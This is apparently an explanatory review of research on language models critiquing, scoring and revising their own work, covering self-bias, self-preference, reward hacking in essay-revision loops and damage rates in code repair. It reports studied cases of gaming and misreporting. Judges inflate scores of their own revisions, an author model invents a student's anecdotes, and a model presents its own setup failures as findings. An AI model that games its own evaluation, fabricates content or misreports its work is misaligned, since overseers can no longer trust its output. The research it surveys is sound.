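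A correct critique can also lead to a bad revision. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a program to tell models exactly which requirements a text still violated, for example that it was 12 words too long. After up to eight revisions, average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Better first drafts did not explain all of the variation. When small models revised identical drafts to an exact length, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 42.5 to 77.1 percentage points more often than the models paired with it. The best models almost always fix the violations they are told about, so their critiques may predict their edits better. But most critiques are vaguer than a word count, and a model that meets a requirement may also make other changes to the text.

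In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a model reads the log of an agent's failed task and proposes an improvement to the agent's own code. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) examined 145 of these modifications. Only 12 fixed the failure that had prompted them, while 16.4 would be expected if the choice of failure made no difference. The system does ask for general improvements instead of specific fixes, but anyone who assumed that a failure caused the edit that followed would probably often be wrong.

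He found a clearer link when small models revised their own written instructions. Qwen3-4B fixed a failure 20 percentage points more often when shown that failure than when shown a similar one. For Phi-4-mini, the difference was 6.7 points and not statistically significant.

A critic's reasons can also be false. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked small open models to choose between short profiles and say what a rejected one lacked. The profile itself contradicted about 32% of the specific complaints, such as a claim that it gave no date of death when it did. Where the fact really was missing, Rastogi added a sentence supplying it. In one of three experiments, but not the other two, this made the model switch to the rejected option significantly more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did.

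An incorrect diagnosis can also lead to an incorrect edit. In another of He's experiments, the instructions contained a bad rule to write counts as words, so the model answered "five" where the correct answer was "5". The model then diagnosed 12 such failures and revised the instructions. Six of the diagnoses blamed the model for not following the rule, when following it had caused the failure. None of the 12 revisions fixed the problem, and two stated the rule more firmly.

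## Essay editing when author and judge share a conversation

A revision loop needs a judge to decide whether each new draft is better than the last. The critic often does this job too, so one model gives advice and then scores the next draft. Two studies from 2024 tested versions of a loop called Self-Refine and found that such scores became more inflated over several rounds of revision.

### One model in every role

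Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had a single model write, criticize and rewrite its own work:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. A second prompt asks the same model for feedback that points to specific passages and proposes a concrete change.
3. A third prompt asks it to rewrite the draft, with all the earlier drafts and feedback in view.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for up to four rounds.

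One of their examples does the same job as `sum_to`. The first draft adds the numbers in a loop, which is correct but slow. The feedback is to use the formula n(n + 1)/2, and the second draft does.

The method required no training, and Madaan and colleagues reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points across seven tasks. That average mixes different kinds of measurement. In dialogue, evaluators preferred GPT-4's revised replies 74.6% of the time and its originals 25.4%, which counted as a gain of 49.2 points. In math, GPT-4 went from solving 92.9% of problems to 93.1%. Math errors are easy to overlook, and ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good. The math gain exceeded five points when an external check showed whether the current answer was wrong.

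Madaan and colleagues measured these gains separately from the refinement loop, using automatic metrics, blind human comparisons and GPT-4's preferences. They did not measure how accurately a model judges its own progress, although one of their tasks, inventing acronyms, depended on it. A new draft of an acronym could be better in one respect and worse in another, so they used the model's own scores to help choose the final version.

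### Twenty-three college essays

Reward hacking means raising a score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a revision loop causes it, using 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One instance of a model acted as the judge, writing advice and giving scores out of 10 for grammar, depth, detail and style, as well as an overall score. A second instance of the same model acted as the author and rewrote the essay to follow the advice. The experiment ran for five rounds with GPT-3.5 in both roles, then for five with GPT-4.

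Two controls scored the essays from outside the conversation. The first was a group of 23 people with a background in the humanities, who used the same rubric as the judge. Three of them rated each version, and nobody rated two versions from the same run. The second was an offline judge, a copy of the model that saw one essay at a time and never advised the author.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then climbed well above the human ones and leveled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. The offline judge, which was the same model outside the conversation, stayed close to the human raters. A general bias toward its own writing therefore cannot explain the inflation, and something about taking part in the conversation must have contributed.

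The judge and the human raters agreed that grammar and punctuation kept improving. Human ratings of the other qualities stopped rising after the first round or fell in the last few rounds.

One published run with GPT-3.5 shows how a score can rise for no good reason. In the essay, a student promises to lead a choral speaking team into the district's top three, and the last line reveals that the team succeeded. In the fourth round, the judge asked for more reflection and for details of how the student had built trust. The author added only reflection, and it deleted the last line without being asked. The judge raised the score for detail from 7 to 8 and did not mention the deletion. Chance may have played a part, since the same score had dropped from 9 to 7 a round earlier, when the author returned the essay essentially unchanged.

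In a run with GPT-4, the judge's feedback repeatedly called for personal anecdotes in an essay about happiness. The author had no information about the student's life, so it invented a lonely semester at college, even though the essay was for a college application, and then a best friend, a lawyer named Lisa. The judge praised both stories and soon gave the essay 10 in every category. A student given the same feedback could have supplied a true story.

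The instructions probably contributed to the decline in human ratings. They required the judge to suggest improvements even to a good essay and the author to make changes instead of copying the text, so neither could stop when the essay was good enough.

### What each role could see

Pan and colleagues suspected that a shared history led both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. To test this, they showed each role either one or three earlier rounds. The table shows the gap between the GPT-3.5 judge's scores and the human scores.

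| | Author sees one earlier round | Author sees three |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge sees one earlier round** | Clear gap | No significant gap |
| **Judge sees three** | No significant gap | Largest gap |

The amount of history cannot fully explain the results. In the two mixed settings, one role saw more history than it did when both roles saw a single round, yet the gap was no longer statistically significant.

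This pattern is hard to explain. If seeing three rounds made the judge lenient, its scores should have been inflated whether the author saw one round or three. Pan and colleagues think that an author and judge with the same history make the same mistakes, but they did not observe those mistakes directly. Each setting also had only 23 essays, so a real gap could fail to reach statistical significance. A stronger test would compare the gaps with one another instead of comparing each with zero.

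A judge's memory of its earlier scores could also affect its later ones. Newer evidence suggests that low scores pull later ones down. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, a note identified the text as a revision and gave a made-up earlier score below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average with the note. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41.

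If GPT-3.5 reacted similarly, its modest early scores should have lowered its later ones. High early scores might keep later ones high, but Kapetanovic and colleagues did not test this. They found that telling GPT-4.1 to disregard the earlier score did not remove its effect on a summary, so leaving the score out of the prompt is safer.

GPT-4 showed less reward hacking than GPT-3.5. Its scores were higher than the human scores in the middle rounds, but the human scores rose later. This is weak evidence that more capable models avoid the problem, because it comes from only two models, both long obsolete.

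### How far a model overrates its own work

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured the inflation in a loop where one model did everything, including approving its own revisions. They defined self-bias as the average amount by which a model overrates its own output:

self-bias = average of (the model's score − the true score)

For translations, a perfect score was 0. Each minor error took off 1 point and each major error 5, down to a minimum of −25. One Yoruba sentence was about mice that were no longer diabetic, but GPT-4's translation was about rats that had developed diabetes. Both GPT-4 and a human rater scored this −11, so the self-bias was 0. After two revisions, the translation still described the rats as diabetic and the human score was still −11, but GPT-4 scored it 0, which raised the self-bias to 11.

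Many small overestimates can cancel out a few large underestimates in an average, so the team also calculated distance skewness. This measure is 0 if the model's errors are symmetric around zero and 1 if the model is always wrong by the same amount in the same direction.

Xu and colleagues tested six models on translation, on writing a text that had to include about 30 given concepts, and on math. Self-bias generally grew over as many as ten rounds. An automatic metric usually stood in for the true score in translation, but a graduate student also scored samples from three models:

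| Model | Self-bias before revision | Self-bias after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |
| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 |

The student's scores showed no measurable improvement in the translations. The translations did rate as more fluent and easier to understand on another automatic metric, so the models may have mistaken smoother English for greater accuracy.

Part of the growth may simply come from selecting high scores that are partly noise. The loop kept a revision only if the model gave it a higher score than the version before. Suppose ten revisions change nothing, and each score is the true score plus normally distributed random noise. The highest of the 11 scores will then exceed the true score by about 1.6 standard deviations of the noise on average, even if the model has no preference for its own work. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement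 Loops* (2026) reports this effect in systems that rewrite their own instructions. One system that used 16 test items overstated its performance by 26 points.

Xu and colleagues also found that LLaMA2-7B's self-bias was 8.75 when it wrote one translation and 20.9 when it picked the best of 32, which fits this explanation. But selection cannot explain Pan and colleagues' results, because in their experiment every revised essay became the next draft, whatever its score.

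Larger model size and outside feedback both reduced self-bias. Self-bias leveled off after the fifth round in the largest LLaMA2 model, with 70 billion parameters, but kept growing in the two smaller ones. The outside feedback came from a separate model that was given a correct translation and reported each error's location, type and severity without supplying the correction. With this feedback, the translations improved from round to round, and the human score for the sentence about the mice rose from −11 to −1 in two revisions. The models could repair errors that were accurately described to them, but in ordinary use nobody has a correct translation to give the critic.

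### Drift without the right to edit

In the essay experiment, the judge only suggested changes (level three of the permission scale), and a second instance of the model made them. The judge's scores drifted anyway, so taking away a critic's right to edit would not have prevented the drift. A more promising remedy is to have a judge in a fresh context give the score, as the offline judge did.

The results support one worry about self-justification, that a critic may be too lenient toward a revision that follows its advice. Self-attribution bias may contribute to this leniency. The judge erred by giving too much praise, so the results do not show that a critic exaggerates flaws to justify its edits.

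Neither study provides much support for the other two worries. The deleted last line is an example of a hidden change, but neither team counted such changes. Accountability was not at risk in the essay experiment, because the transcript preserved every draft, critique and score. The models that Xu and colleagues tested did revise and approve their own work, at level five. But the team did not run the same loop with a separate reviser, so we can't tell from the results how much of the self-bias came from allowing the models to edit.

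### Loops with newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the essay experiment with human raters and models from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent test may be *Review Arcade* by Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in which Qwen3.6-35B reviewed and edited 984 research papers for ten rounds. Each review covered only the current version of the paper. The table compares the overall scores before and after editing.

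| Permitted edits | Score rose | Score fell |
|---|---|---|
| None (repeated reviews) | 27% | 28% |
| Cosmetic changes only | 36% | 22% |
| Any change, including invented results | 36% | 28% |

More than half of the scores changed even when the paper did not, which means much of the change was noise. Cosmetic editing still raised scores by a small but statistically significant amount. Allowing the model to invent results did not raise scores more, perhaps because it rarely did so or because the invented results made the papers inconsistent. No people rated the edited papers, so some of the rise may reflect clearer writing.

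AI reviewers may also give higher scores to papers edited by a related model. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 rewrote 60 papers. AI reviewers raised the papers' scores more often than they lowered them, and the increases tended to be larger when the reviewer was also a GPT model than when it was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Training can produce a much larger gap. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model judged its own answers to grade-school math problems and learned from those verdicts. The share it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Rewarding correct answers instead of approved ones removed the inflation.

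Some editing loops settle on a final version without obvious harm. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 to improve 50 research abstracts ten times each, with no critique or score between rounds. Most of the editing happened in the first few rounds. With randomness set to zero, every abstract reached a version that GPT-5.5 returned unchanged, after 2.6 rounds on average. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared versions of ten abstracts and preferred the final one every time. No people checked Gemini's judgments, but the study suggests that a capable model can stop editing when nothing forces it to continue.

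A separate judge can also fail if it lacks the relevant evidence. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent edit a website to attract more sign-ups from simulated users. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but sign-ups did not rise in 56% of them. A stronger model then judged the edits from the site's files and the changes, without seeing the sign-ups. Of the changes it accepted, 44% reduced sign-ups, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. The simulated users followed a fixed formula, so the judge may have made some of these errors because it failed to guess the formula, not because it was lenient. On another task, where success was visible in the work itself, the judge accepted no false improvements.

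## Models reviewing work they have just written

A critic that rewrites work will be judging its own writing in the next round. In the essay experiment, the judge's scores drifted upward even though it only gave advice. Several newer studies had models judge their own work, and the results point to two tendencies that are easy to confuse.

Self-attribution bias means rating the same work more favorably when the conversation presents it as the rater's own. Self-preference means favoring one's own work over other work of equal quality, whether or not anyone says who wrote it. A new conversation can hide that the critic wrote the latest version of `sum_to`, but the code itself stays the same. It might therefore remove self-attribution bias but not self-preference.

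### One patch in two conversations

A chat model receives a conversation as a list of messages, each with a label that marks it as the user's or the assistant's. The assistant's messages are the model's own turns. Khullar and colleagues used this structure to change who appeared to have written a piece of work. They asked ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for ratings in three arrangements:

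- The work appears in a user's message at the start of a new conversation.
- The work appears in the assistant's previous turn, and the user then asks for a rating.
- The model writes the work and rates it in the same turn.

In one experiment, models wrote patches for real software problems from SWE-bench and rated each patch's correctness on a ten-point scale. Each project's own tests showed which patches worked. The team chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be plausible.

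A useful rater gives working patches higher scores than broken ones. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how reliably it does so. It is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch scores higher than a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counting as half. A perfect rater has an AUROC of 1, and a rater that guesses has 0.5. Suppose two broken versions of `sum_to` score 2 and 4, and two working versions score 6 and 9. In all four pairings of a working version with a broken one, the working version scores higher, so the AUROC is 1. If the broken versions score 5 and 7 instead, the broken version with 7 beats the working version with 6, and the AUROC falls to 0.75.

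When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new conversation, its AUROC was 0.99. This fell to 0.92 when the patch was in its previous turn and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. The chance of rating a broken patch above a working one rose from about 1% to 8% and 11%, respectively. The AUROC fell because the scores of broken patches rose more than those of working ones. Raising every score equally would not have changed it.

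The bias also affected decisions. In another test, models decided whether to approve patches that all contained a security flaw. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch when judging its own earlier turn. A ratio like this can exaggerate a change if approval was rare to begin with, but some individual ratings swung from one end of the scale to the other. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, and 0 when it had just disclosed them itself. Swings in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

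A critic at level five of the permission scale is in much the same position, because it edits the work and then approves it in the same conversation. One difference is that these models judged their own patches and actions, while a critic that changes one line of `sum_to` is judging a function written mostly by someone else.

### Stated and implied authorship

Telling a model that it wrote a patch had little effect on its rating. Khullar and colleagues showed models insecure patches in new conversations and described the patch as the model's own, described it as another model's, or didn't mention an author. Each model's average ratings under these descriptions were typically within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. The large shifts came when the structure of the conversation implied that the model had written the patch and it really had.

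To separate these two conditions, the team also placed one model's patches in another model's previous turn. Ratings rose much less, and often not at all. Claude Sonnet 4 had an AUROC of 0.99 on GPT-5's patches even when the conversation presented them as Claude's. The follow-up format therefore can't explain the leniency by itself, since it would have made Claude lenient toward GPT-5's patches too. Khullar and colleagues infer that models recognize their own answers, but they did not establish how.

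Some models, however, also became more lenient toward supplied actions in a test of computer use. Results on supplied essays are harder to interpret. In a ranking by average shift, seven of the ten models judged essays more harshly when the conversation attributed the essays to them, but the paper's text describes favorable shifts as more common. Both could be true if the harsh shifts were rarer but larger.

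Given these findings, testing a critic only on code it didn't write can be misleading. A developer might collect buggy programs from other sources, place them in the critic's previous turn, measure an AUROC of 0.99 and conclude that the critic can safely review its own repairs. The AUROC could drop to around 0.9 once the critic writes the repairs itself, and the original test would not detect the drop.

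Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating the security of code, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. The conversations they tested were short, so an agent that has worked on a program for hours might behave differently.

### Errors that models leave in their own answers

A lenient rating is one way for a self-review to fail. Another is for the model to leave an error alone that it would correct in someone else's work. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by planting the same error in two places. In one condition, a user's message asked for 1 + 1 and gave the answer 3. In the other, the wrong answer appeared at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continued from there. Tsui defined the blind spot as

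blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A blind spot of 0% means that the error's location makes no difference, and 100% means that the model never recovers from an error in its own reply. Across 14 open models without extended reasoning, the average blind spot was 64.5%. Lack of knowledge can't explain the results for Claude Sonnet 4, which Tsui tested separately. It reached the right answer to trivial questions 99.7% of the time when the error was the user's, and 42.7% of the time when the error was in its own reply.

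Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. The table shows how often the 14 models ended with the right answer.

| Questions | Error in the model's reply | Error in the model's reply, then "Wait" | Error in the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 49.9% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| Grade-school math | 18.3% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
| Harder math | 20.0% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

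Every item in this test contained an error, so the results measure something like how often the model repairs wrong answers, but not how often it damages correct ones. A model that reads "Wait" after a correct answer might abandon that answer, and this situation would come up often for a critic that reviews mostly correct work.

Tsui traced the blind spot to training data. In ordinary sets of example answers, the median answer contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that signal a change of mind. In two large sets of worked reasoning, the medians were 30 and 170. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of such reasoning cut its blind spot by 76%.

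Tsui also looked for the cause inside two small models. At each word, a model's internal state is a long list of numbers. Tsui calculated the average difference between the lists for errors in the model's reply and the lists for errors in the user's message. Subtracting this difference while Llama 3.1 8B processed an error in its own reply raised its accuracy on grade-school math from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%. A random change of the same size raised it only to 2.8%. Accuracy was still higher, at 65.2%, when the error was in the user's message. Only the message label differed between the two conditions, so Tsui describes this as an effect of roles in a conversation and makes no claim about whether models know what they wrote.

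Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, which seems to conflict with Khullar and colleagues' finding that more reasoning did not help. The tasks may explain the difference. Tsui's models were in the middle of an answer and could still change course, as they had been trained to do, whereas Khullar and colleagues' models had to judge work they had already finished.

Models find their own errors much harder to catch than planted ones. Tsui took mistakes that three small models had made and failed to correct, and showed each model its own mistakes in a user's message instead of the model's own turn. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of these mistakes, depending on the model and the source of the questions. In many of the other cases, the model probably did not know the right answer. Larger models might do better.

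### A second review in a new session

*Cross-Context Review* tested the practical remedy on 30 short programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. After five errors were planted in each, Claude reviewed them in four ways. In the table, precision is the share of reported problems that matched a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the review found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is high only if both are high. All figures are averages over the documents.

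| Review | What the reviewer could see | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New session | The work | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session with the request | The original request and the work | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | The whole conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

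The new session clearly beat a second review in the same session, but its lead over a single review in the same session is less certain. The paper's first version reported that the new session was significantly better than every alternative. Its author, Song Tae-Eun, later checked the records and published a correction. In one of the three same-session runs, 92% of the problem descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so Song could not confirm that they were the model's unedited output. That run had also scored well below the other two. Without it, the lead shrank to 1.5 points, which chance could easily produce (*p* = 0.26). The new session came first in only one of the three runs.

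The single review is arguably the fairer comparison, because the new session also reviewed each document only once. That comparison provides no firm evidence that a fresh context helps. However, the experiment might have underestimated the benefit, because Claude planted the errors deliberately in a separate step, so the same-session reviewer was not looking at mistakes it had made while writing. Khullar and colleagues found that self-attribution bias is usually weaker for work supplied to a model than for work the model wrote itself.

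Language also makes the comparison harder to interpret. The documents and the same-session reviews were in Korean, but the reviews from new sessions were in English. Claude may reason better in English, which would favor the new sessions. But the scoring program compared the wording of each review with Korean descriptions of the errors, which would lower the new sessions' scores.

Claude missed more than 70% of the planted errors with every review method. A fresh session can also overlook a whole category of mistakes. When Song had a new session review a draft of the paper itself, the session found 15 errors but missed that 7 of the 15 references had false author names or wrong initials. Another new session, asked specifically to check the references, found those mistakes.

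### Preference for work without a name on it

The strongest evidence that a fresh context isn't enough comes from medicine. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues tested eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family, on 620 questions from practicing physicians. Each model answered every question and then ranked all eight answers, which were shown in random order without the names of the models that wrote them.

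A model might rank its own answer first because it really is the best. To allow for this, the team compared the judges' rankings of the same answer:

rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own author

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did on average, by a mean of 1.22 places. This rank bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It averaged 1.26 places when the models had no list of grading criteria. In simulated consultations with patients, it was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

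Ansari and colleagues named the model that wrote each answer on a subset of 200 questions, and the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Like Khullar and colleagues, they found that an explicit statement of authorship did not increase the bias. But here the bias was already present in a new conversation with no names, so something about the answers themselves, such as their style or the evidence they relied on, must have led the models to favor their own.

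A model can favor its own answers simply because it still believes they are correct. If it believes that a certain drug is the best treatment, it will recommend that drug when it answers and approve of the recommendation when it judges. A reader's comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, headed *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, makes this point about any evaluator that has to work out the answer for itself. Two instances of one model tend to reach the same answer, so each is more likely to mark the other's correct. Physicians had not finished rating the answers in the study, so it is not known whether the model that wrote them or the other judges rated them more accurately.

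Other studies disagree about how common self-preference is. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that much apparent self-preference is confusion, because a model that gets a question wrong often can't tell which answer is right either. After correcting for this, the study found that nearly all the measured self-preference disappeared on a set of math problems, but 7 of 11 models still showed it on a broad multiple-choice test. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that, of 20 models, 8 favored their own work, 9 were biased against it (Claude Sonnet 4.5 most strongly) and 3 were close to neutral.

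Part of the disagreement may come from whether models score answers or rank them. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own medical answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. Such a critic might seem strict when asked whether its repair is good enough, but still favor the repair when asked to choose between it and the original.

A critic's choice between its own version and the original is especially risky when the original is a person's work, because the person's version may well be better. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own staff's work and grades the results by the standard it sets for employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met that standard. A critic that favored its own version could replace a good paragraph with a worse one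 and then approve the change.

A model can badly misread its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment from the previous round of tests in which GPT-6 Astra set the limit on other models' output too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

If a model favors its own work over a person's, it may be partly because it prefers AI writing in general. Ansari and colleagues cite a study in which AI judges favored AI-written medical answers over human ones, apparently because of their length and language. In Ansari and colleagues' own data, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. So if a critic lengthens a document while fixing it, other models may rate the result higher too.

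### A new session or a different model

Starting a new session seems to be enough to avoid self-attribution bias. GPT-5's AUROC on its own patches was 0.99 in a new conversation, the same as Claude Sonnet 4's on those patches, so using a different model added nothing. But both scores were close to the maximum, and a harder test might have separated the two models. Khullar and colleagues consider the bias relatively easy to avoid this way. Developers may still be tempted to ask for a review in the same conversation, because the model can reuse computation it has already done.

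A new session can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. Suppose the model wrote `range(1, n)` in `sum_to` because it had wrongly learned that Python's `range` includes the upper limit. A new session of the same model would probably make the same mistake and approve the function. A different model might catch it. Running `sum_to(4)` would reveal the error regardless of which model reviewed the code, so an external check is better than either review where one exists.

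The reviewing model also has to be different enough from the author, because related models can favor each other's work. Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. This figure averages the author's ranking of its own answer with the ranking by the other model in its family. If only the author had favored the answer, the average would have been about 0.6 places. The higher figure implies that the related model shared most of the preference, although Ansari and colleagues caution that properly separating self-preference from family preference would take more models per family. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found a similar pattern among models that handle both images and text. In 9 of 12 pairings of models based on Qwen, the judge favored the other model's work.

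A reviewer from another model family might not share the author's preferences, but if it is less capable, it may miss errors that the author would catch in a new session. It also has preferences of its own, which is why Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from several families. For a critic that may edit but not approve (level four), the choice of judge therefore matters as much as the limit on the critic's power. If the judge is the same model as the critic in a new session, it won't see that it made the edit, but it may still prefer the edited version because it reads like its own work.

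## What revisers break in working code and documents

A judge that favors its own edits does little harm if the edits are good. Their quality depends on the repair rate and the damage rate, which are easiest to measure on programs because tests can show whether each version works.

### Up to 100 rounds without a test

Wang-Lin and colleagues measured the two rates in an automatic bug-fixing loop. They chose 20 programming-contest problems and 40 C++ programs that people had submitted for each. A model reviewed and patched each program for up to 100 rounds. The researchers graded every version with hidden tests, about 23 per problem. The model had no access to the results and no memory of earlier rounds.

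The prompt contained the program but not the problem it had to solve, so fixing bugs was partly guesswork. With `range(1, n)`, `sum_to` adds only the numbers below n. That is a bug if the user wanted n included, but the code doesn't show whether they did.

The team tested two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one version of the loop, the model rewrote the whole program, while in the other it fixed only the most important bug by replacing a single passage. The table gives the rates per round with randomness set to zero, and the last column gives the result of the break-even formula, *r*/(*r* + *d*). The rates cover whole runs, so a program that started correct counts toward the repair rate if the model broke it and later fixed it.

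| Model and type of edit | Program at the start | Repair rate | Damage rate | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, one passage | Correct | 6.2% | 29.3% | 17% |
| Gemini, one passage | Wrong | 2.3% | 26.1% | 8% |
| Gemini, whole program | Correct | 4.0% | 16.5% | 20% |
| Gemini, whole program | Wrong | 10.1% | 7.3% | 58% |
| Qwen, one passage | Correct | 4.1% | 42.4% | 9% |
| Qwen, one passage | Wrong | 0.4% | 44.0% | 1% |
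| Qwen, whole program | Correct | 1.6% | 9.9% | 14% |
| Qwen, whole program | Wrong | 1.9% | 6.3% | 23% |

Among programs that started correct, Qwen did the most damage when it edited one passage at a time. Each round broke 42.4% of the correct versions and repaired 4.1% of the wrong ones. The next row's 44.0% break rate, for programs that started wrong, is less certain because few of them ever became correct and could then break. Repairs outpaced damage in only one row, where Gemini rewrote whole programs that had started wrong.

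Suppose an author gets 80 of 100 programs right and Gemini rewrites all of them once. At its rates of breaking correct programs and repairing wrong ones, it would break about 13 and repair 2, leaving 69 correct. At those rates, it would break as many programs as it repaired if the author had gotten 38% right.

This calculation assumes that every correct program is equally likely to be damaged, but Gemini's whole-program rewrites broke 16.5% of correct versions in runs that started correct and only 7.3% in runs that started wrong. In the second group, every correct version was Gemini's own repair. Wang-Lin and colleagues suspect that a model can often write a program correctly in only one way and makes mistakes when given other correct versions, which would explain why Gemini broke its own versions less often. The rates are also averages over many rounds, and the first round may differ from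 the rest.

When the team allowed some randomness, the rates for whole-program rewrites fell below 2%. This may be partly because runs continued after a program had stopped changing, and the rounds without changes lowered the averages. In runs that started from a correct version, single-passage edits still broke about a fifth of the correct versions per round.

### Edits that undo each other

One of the programs calculated the length of a piece of text as `l - k + 1`. Gemini changed this to `l - k`, then changed it back in the next round. With no memory and no randomness, it would have kept switching between the two forever. In its first-round explanation, Gemini concluded that the length should be `l - k + 1`, the version it was removing, so someone who read only the explanation would have misunderstood the edit.

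Such cycles were longer and much more common when the model replaced one passage at a time. Some alternated between correct and wrong versions, so whether the final program worked depended on when the loop stopped.

Wang-Lin and colleagues also found a signal inside Qwen that controls how readily it edits. Like Tsui, they compared averages of the model's internal states, here between programs that Qwen rated at least 90% likely to have a bug and programs it rated at least 90% likely to have none. Subtracting half of this difference while Qwen worked stopped all editing, so it preserved every correct program but repaired none of the wrong ones. Adding the difference made Qwen report more problems. When they added a large amount, Qwen described a program that printed "Hello, World!" as correct and as containing a bug in the same sentence. When they subtracted an equally large amount, it accepted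 a program that printed "Hello, Word!".

The damage therefore seems to start, at least partly, when the reviser wrongly decides that a bug exists. A critic with the same tendency that could only critique would report the same nonexistent bugs, but the author could reject the reports before anything changed. Turning the signal down suppressed real repairs along with false ones, so it can't replace better judgment.

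### Revision guided by test results

Larger models with information about a program's purpose would probably do better than these two. But test results also seem to make a large difference for the same model. *Reassessing One-Round Test-Time Refinement for Code Generation* (2026) compares two ways of revising identical first drafts: Self-Debug, which shows the model what happened when the program ran, and Self-Refine, which relies on the model's own feedback. Both methods were tested for one round with seven models on three sets of Python problems, giving 21 combinations of model and problem set.

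| Method | Accuracy rose | No change | Accuracy fell | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Debug | 16 | 5 | 0 | +9.57 points |
| Self-Refine | 4 | 1 | 16 | −8.07 points |

Self-Debug rarely damaged a correct draft, while Self-Refine often broke more programs than it repaired. Self-Refine also used more compute. Running the code helped only when the model acted on the failures and its changes worked.

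Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, gave seven models up to four chances to repair a program after seeing its error message. All seven improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval and by 16.0 to 30.0 points on another set of short Python tasks. At least three quarters of the gain came in the first two rounds of repair. Even the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, improved from 67.1% to 76.8% on HumanEval.

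As in the second GPT-4 experiment that Reitich discusses, the loop stopped as soon as a program passed its tests, so no revision could lower the score. The same tests produced the error messages and decided the final score, so some repairs may have satisfied the tests without solving the whole problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest gain on HumanEval, but some of it probably came from fixing formatting, because the model's reasoning text sometimes interfered with extracting the code from its first answer.

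Models fixed about 77% of errors caused by an undefined name, where the error message includes the missing name, but only about 45% of errors where the program ran and gave a wrong answer. The `sum_to` bug is of the second kind. A failed test would show that `sum_to(4)` returned 6 instead of 10, but the model would still have to work out why.

*Looping Is Not Reliability* (Gao, Yang and Yang, 2026) shows that a model can break working code if it keeps revising. In repeated runs, Qwen2.5-7B revised each of 30 faulty functions three times, whether or not the current version worked. Even when the model received up-to-date results from some of the tests, the share of correct functions fell from 82.0% after the first revision to 67.3% after the second. Over the same runs, the share that had been correct at some point rose to 84.7%. These figures imply that the second revision broke about a fifth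 of the functions that the first had repaired.

Outdated test results can also lead a model to break working code. In one case, the model corrected a text-encoding function that shifted letters by 12 places instead of 4, but restored the 12 when it received the old failure report again. To measure this effect, Gao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-14B correct functions in 135 trials. It broke 34 of them when it saw a failure report from an older, faulty version, and 4 when it saw current results.

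### Fixing a bug that is already fixed

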